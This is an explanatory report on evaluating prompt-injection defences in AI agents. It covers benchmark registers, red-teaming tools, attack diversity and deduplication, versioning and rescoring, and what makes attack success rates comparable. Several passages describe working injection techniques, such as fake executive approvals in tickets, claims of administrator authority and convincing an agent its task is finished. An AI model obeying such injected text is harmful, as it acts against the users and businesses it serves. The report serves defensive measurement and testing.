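None of the four is about whether the benchmark measures what its author thinks it does. Automated checks confirm that the repository is public and that the entry identifies one exact commit (a saved state of the code). Anthropic's Claude then reads the code to see whether the tasks exist, look runnable and match their description, and whether they contain anything dangerous, such as a routine that steals passwords. A maintainer can override Claude's objections. According to Inspect Evals, a benchmark no longer has to meet the guidelines on validity and scoring to be accepted. The shop's refund benchmark could therefore probably be listed, even though the maintainers used to reject most evaluations that had no outside publication or users.

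The older evaluations remain in the central package, but outsiders now have less freedom to change them. After the switch, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomed repairs from anyone who added tests and had a person review any code written by AI. By the release of UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November, the maintainers accepted code only from contributors they had approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload the logs that demonstrate it. One likely reason for the restriction is that coding agents have made repairs much easier to write than to check.

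Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, now maintains Inspect Evals. The release page still lists the UK AISI as the package's author but does not list a current funder.

### What a register can't guarantee

The change moved work and risk from the central team to authors and users:

| | Single repository | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Maintainers examine the code and compare scores before accepting it | Checks cover whether the code is safe, looks runnable and matches its description |
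| Breakage | One update can break many evaluations, but one team can repair them all | Faults stay within one evaluation, but its author has to repair them |
| Discovery | One list and one package to install | One list, with a separate installation for each evaluation |
| Abandonment | The central team inherits the code | The listing can outlast anyone's interest in the code |

The maintainers cite Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, as a precedent. Its developers originally kept its packages, called charts, in one repository, which grew too large to sustain. Authors now keep charts in their own repositories, and people find them through a central site, Artifact Hub.

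Helm's experience is good evidence that a register can keep growing after a single repository has become unmanageable, but weaker evidence about quality. A broken chart will often fail visibly when someone installs it, whereas a benchmark with a broken success check still produces a score. One of AgentDojo's checks, for example, recorded successful attacks as failures. Chart authors may also have a reason to maintain their charts because they depend on the software they package. A benchmark's author may have little reason to continue once the paper is out, especially since Chu and colleagues found that adoption doesn't follow code quality.

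Pinning a commit protects users from unexpected changes, but it delays repairs. If the shop's team corrects its refund check, people who follow the register's instructions will keep running the faulty version until someone updates the entry. If the team deletes its repository, the register's link will break, and the benchmark will remain available only if someone has forked it. Archiving each listed version, where the licence allows it, would reduce that risk.

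### Attack collections in testing tools

Companies can also get test attacks from open-source tools such as garak, PyRIT and promptfoo. A tester runs the tool against their own application, which already has a role, tools and data, so the testing tool's maintainers mainly need to keep its attacks and scoring methods up to date.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* describes how PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, is divided into datasets of malicious prompts, orchestrators that carry out attack strategies, scoring engines, and connections to the systems under test. A contributor can therefore add prompts to a dataset without changing the other parts, while a new kind of multi-step attack may need a new orchestrator.

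Promptfoo also has a database that summarises attacks from research papers. An entry can alert a tester to a threat soon after a paper is published, but somebody still has to turn the paper into working code and deal with the problems Fang and colleagues encountered.

Whoever controls a tool decides which attacks it runs by default, so a buyer should find out who that is before treating a clean result as independent evidence. A long list of attacks isn't much reassurance either, because many may be the same attack reworded.

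### Do more attacks mean more coverage?

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 study that compared the prompt injections produced by two automated attack tools. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran the tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

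The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. In its worst result, the copy trained on PISmith's larger set failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy. The team had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

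The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups the team tried. That isn't strong evidence on its own, since a fair coin has a 31% chance of landing heads at least three times in four tosses. The two tools also differ in more than the size of their collections. The experiment is a good reason not to judge a collection by its size, but it doesn't show that extra attacks do harm.

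The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to repetition. A tool that finds a working trick, such as convincing the agent that it has already finished the user's task, tends to reuse that trick everywhere. Both tools include checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the new study's measure, both tools' sets of attacks stopped gaining much variety early on.

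He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more detail in an earlier paper from the same three universities, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of fixed attacks and RL-Hammer attacks, the latter clustered around two templates. The success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The team concluded that the training had failed to improve robustness against unseen strategies, but what appears to be the same training reduced the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%. Training on repetitive attacks seems to have helped in general, but not against that one family.

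He and colleagues also tried rewarding RL-Hammer for using new strategies. They divided each run into five phases and trained a fresh model on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, the success rate of an unseen attack rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The fall is large mainly because the rate started so high, and the two runs ended only five points apart.

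People also reuse attacks. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from a competition the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. A "meaningful share" used the same move in different applications. For instance, the trick that got a fake executive approval past an expenses assistant also made a supply assistant order 50 times too much stock. Lambda's summary doesn't give a figure for that share, but the example shows how a bank and a hospital could contribute separate scenarios that test the same weakness.

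Repetition can distort a benchmark's score as well as a model's training. Suppose the shop collects 100 attacks, of which 80 are rewordings of the fake-approval trick and the other 20 each use a different technique. If the assistant resists every fake approval but 10 of the others succeed, the attack success rate is 10%. An attacker needs only one technique that works, though, and 10 of the 21 techniques (48%) work against this assistant.

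### What deduplication should count

Deleting identical texts removes very little repetition, because changing one word makes a text count as new. A common alternative is to convert each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discard attacks whose numbers are close together, but this can discard the wrong ones. *CoFiBreak* (2026) found that, for jailbreaks, the similarity between embeddings depends more on what the attacker wants than on the strategy used to get it. Two different tricks for obtaining a refund might therefore look like duplicates, and a trick already in the library might look new when the attacker uses it to ask for a phone number.

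*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) counts techniques instead. It uses PIAtlas, a classification from *SoK* (2026) that sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the goal or where the text appears. The version it uses has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Coverage is the share of these with at least one successful attack. The usual benchmarks for testing agent defences contain attacks from only two to four of the six classes.

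Coverage and attack success rate can rank attacks and defences differently. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE, an attack tool whose developers compared a search that refines what works with one that keeps trying new approaches. The first had the higher success rate (45.5% against 40.0%) but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 81 for the second. Among the defences, PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate more than MELON did, but MELON eliminated more of the distinct vulnerabilities (18.8% against 12.5%).

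The researchers' own tool, AutoPI, writes an attack for every sub-technique in PIAtlas and then reworks the ones that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it succeeded with over 90% of the techniques, while no competing tool exceeded 65%. AutoPI had an advantage because it searched the same list they used to measure coverage. A technique missing from the list wouldn't count for any tool.

Sorting attacks by technique also takes judgement. The typical attack template combines three techniques from two classes. One known trick is to claim administrator authority in capital letters. *SoK* gives two possible classifications for it, depending on whether it works by overriding earlier instructions or by impersonating an insider. A library's maintainers would need to publish their labels and let contributors dispute them.

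Counting cases by technique alone is too coarse for a library of complete scenarios. A fake approval uses the same technique in a support ticket as in a tool's description, but Sakib and colleagues found that moving an attack like this often changed which of two models was more secure. ASPIRE counts each combination of consequence, method and environment once. For the shop, a useful unit would be the combination of the technique, the attacker's goal and the place where the attacker can write. Two fake approvals in support tickets that both seek an inflated refund would be variants of one case, while the same approval in a scanned letter would be a new case.

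Variants are still worth keeping, because small changes in phrasing can determine whether an attack works. Maintainers could group them, calculate a success rate for each group and average those rates, so that 80 rewordings of one attack count no more than a single unusual attack. They should also publish how often a group had at least one successful variant, since a real attacker can keep rewording an attack until it works.

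## How can a benchmark change without making old scores useless?

Suppose the shop's team discovers that its refund check ignores refunds paid as store credit, so some successful attacks have counted as failures. Leaving the check alone would repeat the mistake in every future score, but repairing it would test next year's assistant more strictly than this year's, so their scores couldn't be compared directly.

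Leaving a benchmark alone doesn't keep it the same. The software around it changes, and better agents may find correct solutions that an old check rejects. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting backlog of defects benchmark maintenance debt. Maintainers therefore have to make changes, label them clearly and find a way to link the old scores to the new ones.

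### A number for scores and a letter for commands

Inspect Evals gives every task a two-part version, such as 3-A. The number is a comparability version. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, it goes up whenever an edit could make the same model's results non-comparable. The examples are:

- bug fixes that affect results
- changes to the scoring logic
- changes to the dataset
- changes to settings that influence the model's behaviour or the scoring
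- changes to prompts or templates

The letter changes when the way testers call the task changes, for example when a maintainer renames a setting, so that old commands fail, or adds a setting that older versions don't recognise. Neither the number nor the letter ever goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C but never 2-A. Each new version also needs a changelog entry.

Suppose the shop's benchmark starts at version 1-A. The team corrects the refund check to include store credit, so the version becomes 2-A. The team then renames the setting for the maximum number of tool calls, and the version becomes 2-B. Testers have to update their commands, but their scores are still comparable. Finally, the team adds a setting for how many attempts an attacker gets and raises the default from one to five. The new setting changes the letter and the new default changes the number, so the version becomes 3-C.

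A maintainer who thinks an edit could affect scores can raise the version number without rerunning any models to prove it. This is a sensible precaution, but the version number doesn't show how large the change was. Correcting one ticket and replacing every attack would both turn version 2 into version 3. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for protecting power grids, limits this problem by changing the version only for the parts that a revision affects. It can do this because it publishes no overall score. The shop could similarly keep its privacy scenarios at version 1 while moving its refund scenarios to version 2, if it reported the two results separately.

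Ordinary software version numbering is less suitable for benchmarks. MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into embeddings, has three-part version numbers. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) explains that the first part marks incompatible code, the second marks added tasks, and the third marks bug fixes and documentation changes. Programmers often treat a change in the third part as safe to ignore, but a bug fix in a success check can change scores a lot.

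A changelog without a comparability version can also mislead readers. The maintainers of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, changed the success criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. They listed the fixes but didn't warn that scores might no longer be comparable. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) applied the new criteria to 800 saved runs from four models. The verdict changed in 77 runs, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Changes in the models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

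Even a good version number is useful only if people report it with the score, as *SecOPD* does for AgentDojo.

### Catching changes that nobody announced

Inspect Evals' scheme depends on someone noticing that an edit could affect scores. Other benchmarks also use content hashes, which are short codes calculated from the contents of files. Changing even one character in a file changes the hash, whether or not whoever made the edit thought it mattered.

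*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026), a benchmark for tools that look for security flaws in code, has a manifest file that records hashes of the answer key and the standard prompt, and the exact saved state of each of the 26 code repositories that the tools search. If someone quietly relabels a flaw, the answer key no longer matches its recorded hash. But these three items don't include the scoring code, which accepts a reported flaw if it is within ten lines of the right place. Reducing that limit to five lines could lower scores without changing any recorded hash. Pellew and Raza disclose that their company makes the tool with the highest main score. Outsiders can use the hashes to check whether the answer key changed after the results came out, but not whether it was fair to begin with.

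*Relic* (2026) describes a system that identifies each evaluator by a hash of its source code. Any edit to the scoring code therefore gives the evaluator a new identity, and each saved result keeps the identity of the evaluator that produced it.

An agent benchmark with a full environment has more parts to track. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, using 31 websites that testers host themselves. Each release has a manifest that identifies the task versions and hashes, the versions of the websites and the benchmark's code, and the machine images (complete copies of the computers the agents work on). To correct anything, the maintainers publish a new manifest and leave the old one unchanged. Each run also records which release and machine image it used, so readers can separate official results from a developer's local experiments.

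*MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 9,740 agent skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to give an agent new abilities. Of these, 7,505 are malicious. Although the collection could easily keep growing, the researchers froze the version used in their paper, including its members, labels and division into training and test data. Correcting a label or adding a new source of skills requires a new release, but clarifying the documentation does not. The old release remains available with its errors, so anyone can check the original results.

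| Scheme | Silent change it catches | What can still change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals' number and letter | None, since a person has to recognise the change | An edit that its author wrongly thinks is harmless |
| RealVuln's hashes | An edited label, prompt or code repository | The scoring code |
| OSWorld 2.0's manifests | A changed task, website, program or machine image | A model that its provider alters without changing its name |
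| MaliciousSkillBench's frozen releases | Skills added to, removed from or relabelled in an old release | The detection tools that people test on it |

Judging models need their own label because a benchmark's maintainers can't hash a model that runs on another company's servers. *ROSE* (2026), a method for scoring AI-written database queries, includes the judge's name and release month in the score's name. The tag "o3-2504" means OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. When the maintainers adopt a new judge, the earlier scores stay published under the old tag.

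Changing the judge can matter even when the ranking stays the same. In tests of *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a system for building agent benchmarks, a judge from a different model family put the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. A company that only wanted the best agent would have chosen the same one with either judge, but a company that required a minimum score would have had to set a new minimum.

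### What repairing Terminal-Bench did to its scores

The best measurement of how repairs affect scores comes from Terminal-Bench, which tests coding agents on command-line tasks. It has no attacker, so its results apply only indirectly to security. Before releasing version 2.0, its developers had people and language models review the tasks, and also looked for ways to cheat. Within months, more than 50 defect reports from users were still open.

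In an audit published in November 2026, Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to check all 89 tasks. One agent collected the task files, logs of earlier runs and users' complaints. A second diagnosed any defect and drafted a repair. A third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution, which is known to be correct, to see whether it still passed. Human maintainers then decided what to change. Human review was needed because only 57% of the tasks the agents flagged were repaired, and the agents missed 29% of the tasks that people repaired.

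The new version, 2.1, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). Some of them had more than one kind of defect:

- In 16 tasks (57% of the 28), the instructions and the check disagreed. One check required the agent to leave a database file identical down to the last byte, which the instructions hadn't mentioned.
- In 12 tasks (43%), something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a web page.
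- In eight tasks (29%), the environment was unsuitable, for example because it had too little memory for a correct solution to run reliably.

The team then tested 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, on both versions. Scores shifted by up to 12 percentage points, and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Resampling the tasks gave a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979.

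Five tasks produced most of the change. Before the repairs, at most 15% of attempts passed each of these tasks. Afterwards more than half did, mainly because the old checks had rejected valid solutions. But the pass rate fell in ten of the repaired tasks. The largest fall, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was in a task where a broken setup had left the check with nothing to compare answers against, so it accepted wrong answers. Averaged over all 89 tasks, the changes raised the pass rate by about four percentage points.

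Adding four points to every old score would still be a poor correction, because agents' scores changed by different amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code gained over seven points more than the overall trend predicted and rose three places in the ranking, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so making them solvable did little to raise the scores of agents that could rarely solve hard tasks.

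Two teams can also repair the same defect differently. The AI company Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. When a task's instructions didn't match its check, Z.ai changed the instructions to state what the check required. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the check to accept any correct solution, because they thought stating the requirement would tell the agent part of the answer. The two versions therefore differ in difficulty, and their scores aren't interchangeable.

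### Which conclusions survive a repair?

The agents kept broadly the same order in version 2.1, so anyone who had used version 2.0 to separate strong agents from weak ones would reach much the same conclusion. The exact scores changed, as did some comparisons between agents with similar scores. Rank correlation can be high despite these changes, because agents that range from very weak to very strong will mostly keep their order even if neighbours swap places.

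Security rankings may be less stable. For instance, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' repair of Agent Security Bench changed which of two models looked more secure. Low attack success rates are sensitive to small corrections. If an assistant appears to resist 98 of 100 attacks and a better check finds three successful attacks that the old one missed, the rate rises from 2% to 5%. A buyer who required a rate below 3% would then reject the assistant.

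### Linking versions with anchor runs

An anchor run retests a system on a new version of a benchmark. Suppose attacks succeed against system A in 20% of cases on version 1 of the shop's benchmark, and against system B in 12% of cases on version 2. B seems to be eight points more secure. The team then reruns A on version 2 and gets 11%. Changing the version lowered A's rate by nine points, and on the same version B is one point worse than A. If each rate came from 200 independent runs, the margin of error on that one-point difference would be about six points, so the test doesn't show that either system is more secure.

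The shop can't use this one anchor to convert all its old scores. Suppose system C had a rate of 30% on version 1. Subtracting the nine points that A dropped would give 21%. Scaling it down in the same proportion as A's score would give 16.5%. A single anchor can't show which is right, and the Terminal-Bench results suggest that C might not follow either rule.

In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) corrected errors in WorkBench, their 2024 benchmark of office tasks for agents, and tested GPT-4 the same way on both versions. GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%, although the corrections changed the wording or the right answer in only 56 of the 690 tasks. Changes to scoring and to some of the data affected about 35 more.

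The amount of progress measured depends on which starting score is used. GPT-4's published score in 2024 was 43%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 97.7% on the corrected benchmark, an apparent gain of about 55 points. Measured from GPT-4's 57%, the gain is about 41 points. Models have clearly improved a great deal, but around a quarter of the apparent gain came from changes in how the researchers ran and scored the test.

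*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends running several anchors on both versions, with the same tasks where possible. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking is stable, maintainers can present the versions as one linked series and publish the evidence for the link. Otherwise, they should treat the results as separate. By this standard, the two versions of Terminal-Bench probably belong in separate tables, because the shifts varied widely even though the ranking was fairly stable.

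It can take many anchors (systems tested on both versions) to establish that the shifts are uniform. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined seven systems tested on two versions of a benchmark from METR, which estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If the new version had multiplied every estimate by the same amount, the line linking the two versions on a logarithmic scale would have had a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. On that line, if one system's estimate was twice another's on the old version, it would be about 2.3 times as large on the new one.

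With only seven systems, such a test can reliably detect a departure from 1 only if it is about 25% or more. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores. Few security benchmarks could use that many. Choosing anchors across the full range of old scores reduces the number needed, so the shop would learn more from one weak, one average and one strong system than from three similar ones.

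Unchanged scenarios can also serve as anchors for comparing scores across versions. If 80 of the shop's 100 scenarios are the same in both versions and the team kept the result for each one, it can compare A and B on those 80 without rerunning anything. The comparison is fair only if both tests used the same harness and settings. It covers a narrower range of attacks than the full benchmark, and the 80 may be easier or harder than the scenarios that needed repair.

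When maintainers don't link a benchmark's old scores to its new ones, researchers sometimes have to estimate the link themselves. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has changed the scale of its overall index at least five times without renaming it, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). For the same models, the median ratio between scores before and after a change ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. The study links the versions with a statistical model that relies on systems tested in several periods, such as GPT-4o, which has results on 17 versions of tests between 2024 and 2026. Because the resulting link depends on the statistical model, it is weaker evidence than rerunning the tests.

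### Paying for reruns, and replacing withdrawn models

Rerunning ordinary tasks can be fairly cheap. Based on Styles and Miller's estimated costs per task, which ignore discounts for repeated text, one run of WorkBench costs about $245 with Claude Fable 5 and $2 with Qwen3.5. Running all 24 of their models costs about $1,340. Old models can be expensive anchors too, as GPT-4 Turbo costs about $212 per run. A security benchmark can cost far more, because it may test each task with many attacks and give the attacker several attempts at each. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a few anchors, rather than every system in the table, after each change in the comparability version.

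If a provider has withdrawn the old model, nobody can run it on the new version of the benchmark. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes installing the old version and running the new model on that instead. The two scores are then comparable, though both contain the old version's errors. This requires maintainers to keep the old software available. When the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, released version 2 in September 2026, they kept the first version's scoring program and machine images so that people could reproduce the old scores, as *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) notes.

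However, an old version may behave differently even if nobody has edited it, as happened with 12 of Terminal-Bench's tasks that stopped working properly. The shop can test for this by rerunning another old model that is still available. If that model no longer gets its original score on version 1, the withdrawn model's score probably isn't a fair comparison.

Saved runs can also be used to update a withdrawn model's score. If the shop has kept the final ledger from every run, it can apply the corrected refund check to those ledgers without calling the model. This works only for repairs to the scoring. If the team has reworded the ticket or changed a tool, the saved runs can't show how the old model would have responded. The team also has to save the right material in advance. *Benchmark Factory* had to rerun models to rescore some earlier runs because the code that the agents wrote hadn't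 been stored.

Rescoring can introduce errors. Liu ran τ²-bench's official rescoring command on saved runs from the benchmark's telecom tasks. In four files, the command misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools the agent had used. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points. A similar file that the command identified correctly received its original score again, which suggests that the misidentification caused the drop. The command printed warnings about individual tool calls but still produced a final score for each file.

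Before trusting a rescored result, the shop should run the old check on the saved runs and confirm that it reproduces the old score. It should then publish a list of the runs whose verdicts changed under the new check, so that others can inspect them. If the model is gone and nobody saved its runs, its score should stay in a table for the old version and should not be converted and listed beside the new results.

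## What else must match before two scores can be compared?

Suppose two companies want to sell the shop an assistant, and both tested theirs on the same version of the same benchmark. One reports an ASR of 2% and the other 9%. The first assistant may be more secure, or its testers may have given the attacker one attempt per scenario while the other company's testers gave fifteen. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help, because the two rates measure different things.

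### The number of attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 15 attempts about 14% of the time (1 − 0.99^15), and at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. One team reported that its jailbreak worked on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an older method, but it had scored the best of 392 replies for its own method and a single reply for the older one.

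Chouldechova and colleagues also tested retries alone, without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries. The five-point gap is only approximate because the two studies used different judges. Still, a new attack should clearly beat plain repetition before anyone credits its design.

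The formula can't convert a published single-attempt ASR into a 15-attempt one. Suppose two assistants both have a single-attempt ASR of 20%. If one always fails in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, its ASR after 15 attempts is still 20%. If the other has a 20% chance of failing in every scenario, its ASR rises to about 96%. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt.

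### Attackers that learn

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) let attackers learn in Security Arena, a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each one, an attacking model writes into a field such as a support ticket or an invoice, and code checks the defending model's output, for example by looking for a forbidden referral code. Eleven scenarios involve indirect prompt injection and six involve leaks of private data. The other four cover insecure output, an unapproved software package and extraction of the system prompt.

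A battle sets one attacker against one defender in one scenario. It lasts up to 15 rounds and stops when an attack succeeds. After each round, the attacker sees the defender's reply and feedback from the success check, while the defender starts each round afresh. Three models each played both roles, giving nine pairings. Each pairing ran five battles per scenario, for a total of 945 battles. The table shows the ASR against each defender.

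| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All four rows come from the same battles, scored as if they had ended earlier. After one round, all three models look almost perfectly secure. Opus and GPT-5.4 swap places between 10 and 15 rounds, though the gaps between them are small enough to be chance. The rates were still rising at round 15, so an attacker with more rounds would probably have done better.

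Jain and colleagues ran a separate test on three scenarios to find out whether learning mattered. Given 15 attempts, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that memory won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 against none is still a large difference. Opus won 11 of the 13, so memory seems to help a strong attacker most.

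The choice of attacker also changes the scores in the main experiment. Across all defenders, Opus won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. If one company tested GPT-5.4 with Opus as the attacker and another tested Gemini with GPT-5.4 as the attacker, they would report 15.2% and 6.7%, and Gemini would look much more secure. But with Opus attacking both, Gemini's rate was 21.0%, higher than GPT-5.4's. An attacking model may also refuse to write some attacks, which lowers the ASR without making the defender safer.

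### Session memory and the harness

In another test on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds. With Opus attacking, the ASR fell from 57.4% to 31.5% over 54 battles in each condition. That is 14 fewer successful attacks, 12 of them in a single scenario about listing action items from a meeting, so memory may not help much elsewhere. The attacker's instructions also assumed a defender without memory. When they instead assumed a defender with memory, attacks succeeded more often against the defender that had it (14.8% of battles) than against the one that didn't (3.7%).

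The right setting depends on the product. The shop's assistant may start a new session for each email from a stranger, but in a chat window it has seen the customer's earlier attempts.

A single paragraph in the system prompt can change the comparison. When the team added one telling the defenders to distrust later additions that contradicted the main document, the ASR over six scenarios fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Successful attacks against Gemini fell from 13 of 15 to none in a scenario where the attacker forges higher reviewer scores for a rejected paper, but the total number of successes across the three defenders didn't change in one where the attacker wants another user's password.

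The team also ran a public competition in which contestants wrote harnesses around one fixed model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It produced 18,422 battles of up to ten rounds. Excluding battles in which the defender's software failed, the ASR ranged from 5.7% to 32.2% across 21 defending harnesses, a spread of 26.5 points. Without the two harnesses that failed often, the spread is 23.7 points. The lower ASRs don't seem to result from harnesses blocking ordinary work. One harness with an ASR of 8.5% passed all of its ordinary tasks when allowed up to three tries, although those tasks came from other scenarios and may have been run on other versions of the harness.

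Parts of the setup that nobody designed for security can also affect scores. Zhu and colleagues note that a cloud service may block a request before the model sees it, and that one harness may repair a badly formatted tool call that another rejects. In a security test, the blocked request and the rejected call would both count as resisted attacks. A company buying the complete product can reasonably count the block in the product's favour, but the block doesn't show how the model would have responded. Zhu and colleagues therefore separate comparisons of models, which need a common harness, from comparisons of complete products, which each use their own harness. The two kinds of score shouldn't be ranked together. Even when two testers share tasks and models, as in the Singapore and Korean leak tests, separately built harnesses can change which model does best.

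### What recorded attacks can measure

Most libraries store attack texts because replaying them is cheaper than running a live attacker. To measure how much effectiveness attacks lose when replayed, Jain and colleagues replayed the input sequences from 62 successful battles three times against each of three defender models. The replays succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model that had originally failed and in 11.8% against the other two.

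A library whose attacks all came from battles against one model will therefore tend to make that model look worse than its rivals. A rival's low score may mean only that nobody has yet looked for its weaknesses. The average also hides large differences between directions of transfer. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials against Gemini, while attacks found against Gemini succeeded in 6 of 114 trials against GPT-5.4. The two groups came from different mixes of scenarios, so this doesn't show that attacks found against one model generally transfer better.

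Libraries should record which model and harness each attack was found against, and collect attacks from several attackers. In the main experiment, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, although they also had three times as many battles. Publishing the attacking program along with the texts it produced would let testers generate new attacks for a new target.

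Stored attacks are more useful for checking whether a repair worked, but the tester needs a baseline. If the shop replays attacks that each succeeded once, about a third may fail even if nobody has changed the assistant. The shop should first replay the attacks several times against the old version, then compare their success rate with the rate against the new version.

Security Arena is a limited guide to products. The defenders in the main experiment had no tools and only wrote structured text, so a "successful" expense approval or door unlocking was just a line of output. The team used GPT models to adjust the scenarios' difficulty, which may have affected which weaknesses the scenarios expose. It also chose scenarios for its larger follow-up tests after seeing the first results. The tested models are no longer the newest, so the effects of attempts, memory and replay are now more useful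 than the ranking.

### What counts as a success

Changing the success check can reorder the models on the same outputs. Security Arena's main checks found 108 successes in the 945 battles. A broader check, which searched the whole output for forbidden content and counted it even in quotations and refusals, found 152. Under the main checks, Opus had the lowest attack success rate (7.9%, against 9.5% for GPT-5.4). Under the broader check, Opus's rate was higher than GPT-5.4's (15.2% against 10.8%). Either gap could be due to chance.

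Neither check is clearly better. The broader one counts cases where an agent repeats a secret the attacker already supplied, which may break the rules without revealing anything new. The main checks miss some real leaks. In one scenario, a filter meant to ignore refusals contains a word that also appears in the protected email address, so it can hide a leak of that address.

If a model judges success, using the same judge for both products doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as:

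measured ASR = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true ASR) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true ASR))

Suppose two assistants each have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each one's outputs correctly. If the judge counts 76% of successful attacks on the first assistant as successes, along with 16% of failed ones, the measured ASR is 46%. If it counts 90% of successful attacks on the second, along with 30% of failed ones, the measured ASR is 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Similarly, Claude 2.1's particular way of answering safely often led judges to label its answers harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each system.

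### Where the attack enters

Sakib and colleagues changed only the location of the attack, and 35 of 78 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. They gave 13 models AgentDojo tasks and an extra tool that the attacker controlled. They put the same text either in the tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would swap, so a swap rate of 45% means they had almost no relationship.

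Averaged over all the models, ASRs were similar for the two locations, at 37.5% for returned text and 31.5% for descriptions. The differences were far larger for individual models. Gemini 3 Flash's ASR rose from 8.8% to 74.6% when the attack moved to the description, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. The only two models with an ASR below 10% for returned text both exceeded 10% for descriptions. For most models, though, testing only returned text made little difference to the measured worst case, understating the higher of the two ASRs by a median of 1.4 percentage points.

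A defence can also work against attacks in one place but not in another. On banking tasks with three models, repeating the user's request reduced the ASR for attacks in text returned by tools from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the ASR for attacks in tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that removed tools before the model saw them stopped every attack in both places, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

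The main experiment used one attack text and two locations, so other attacks might produce different rankings. In a small follow-up outside AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B was more vulnerable to attacks in tool descriptions, the opposite of its result in the main experiment. The shop's own developers wrote its tools, so attacks through the tickets those tools return are the greater concern. A company that installs tools written by strangers needs to test both locations.

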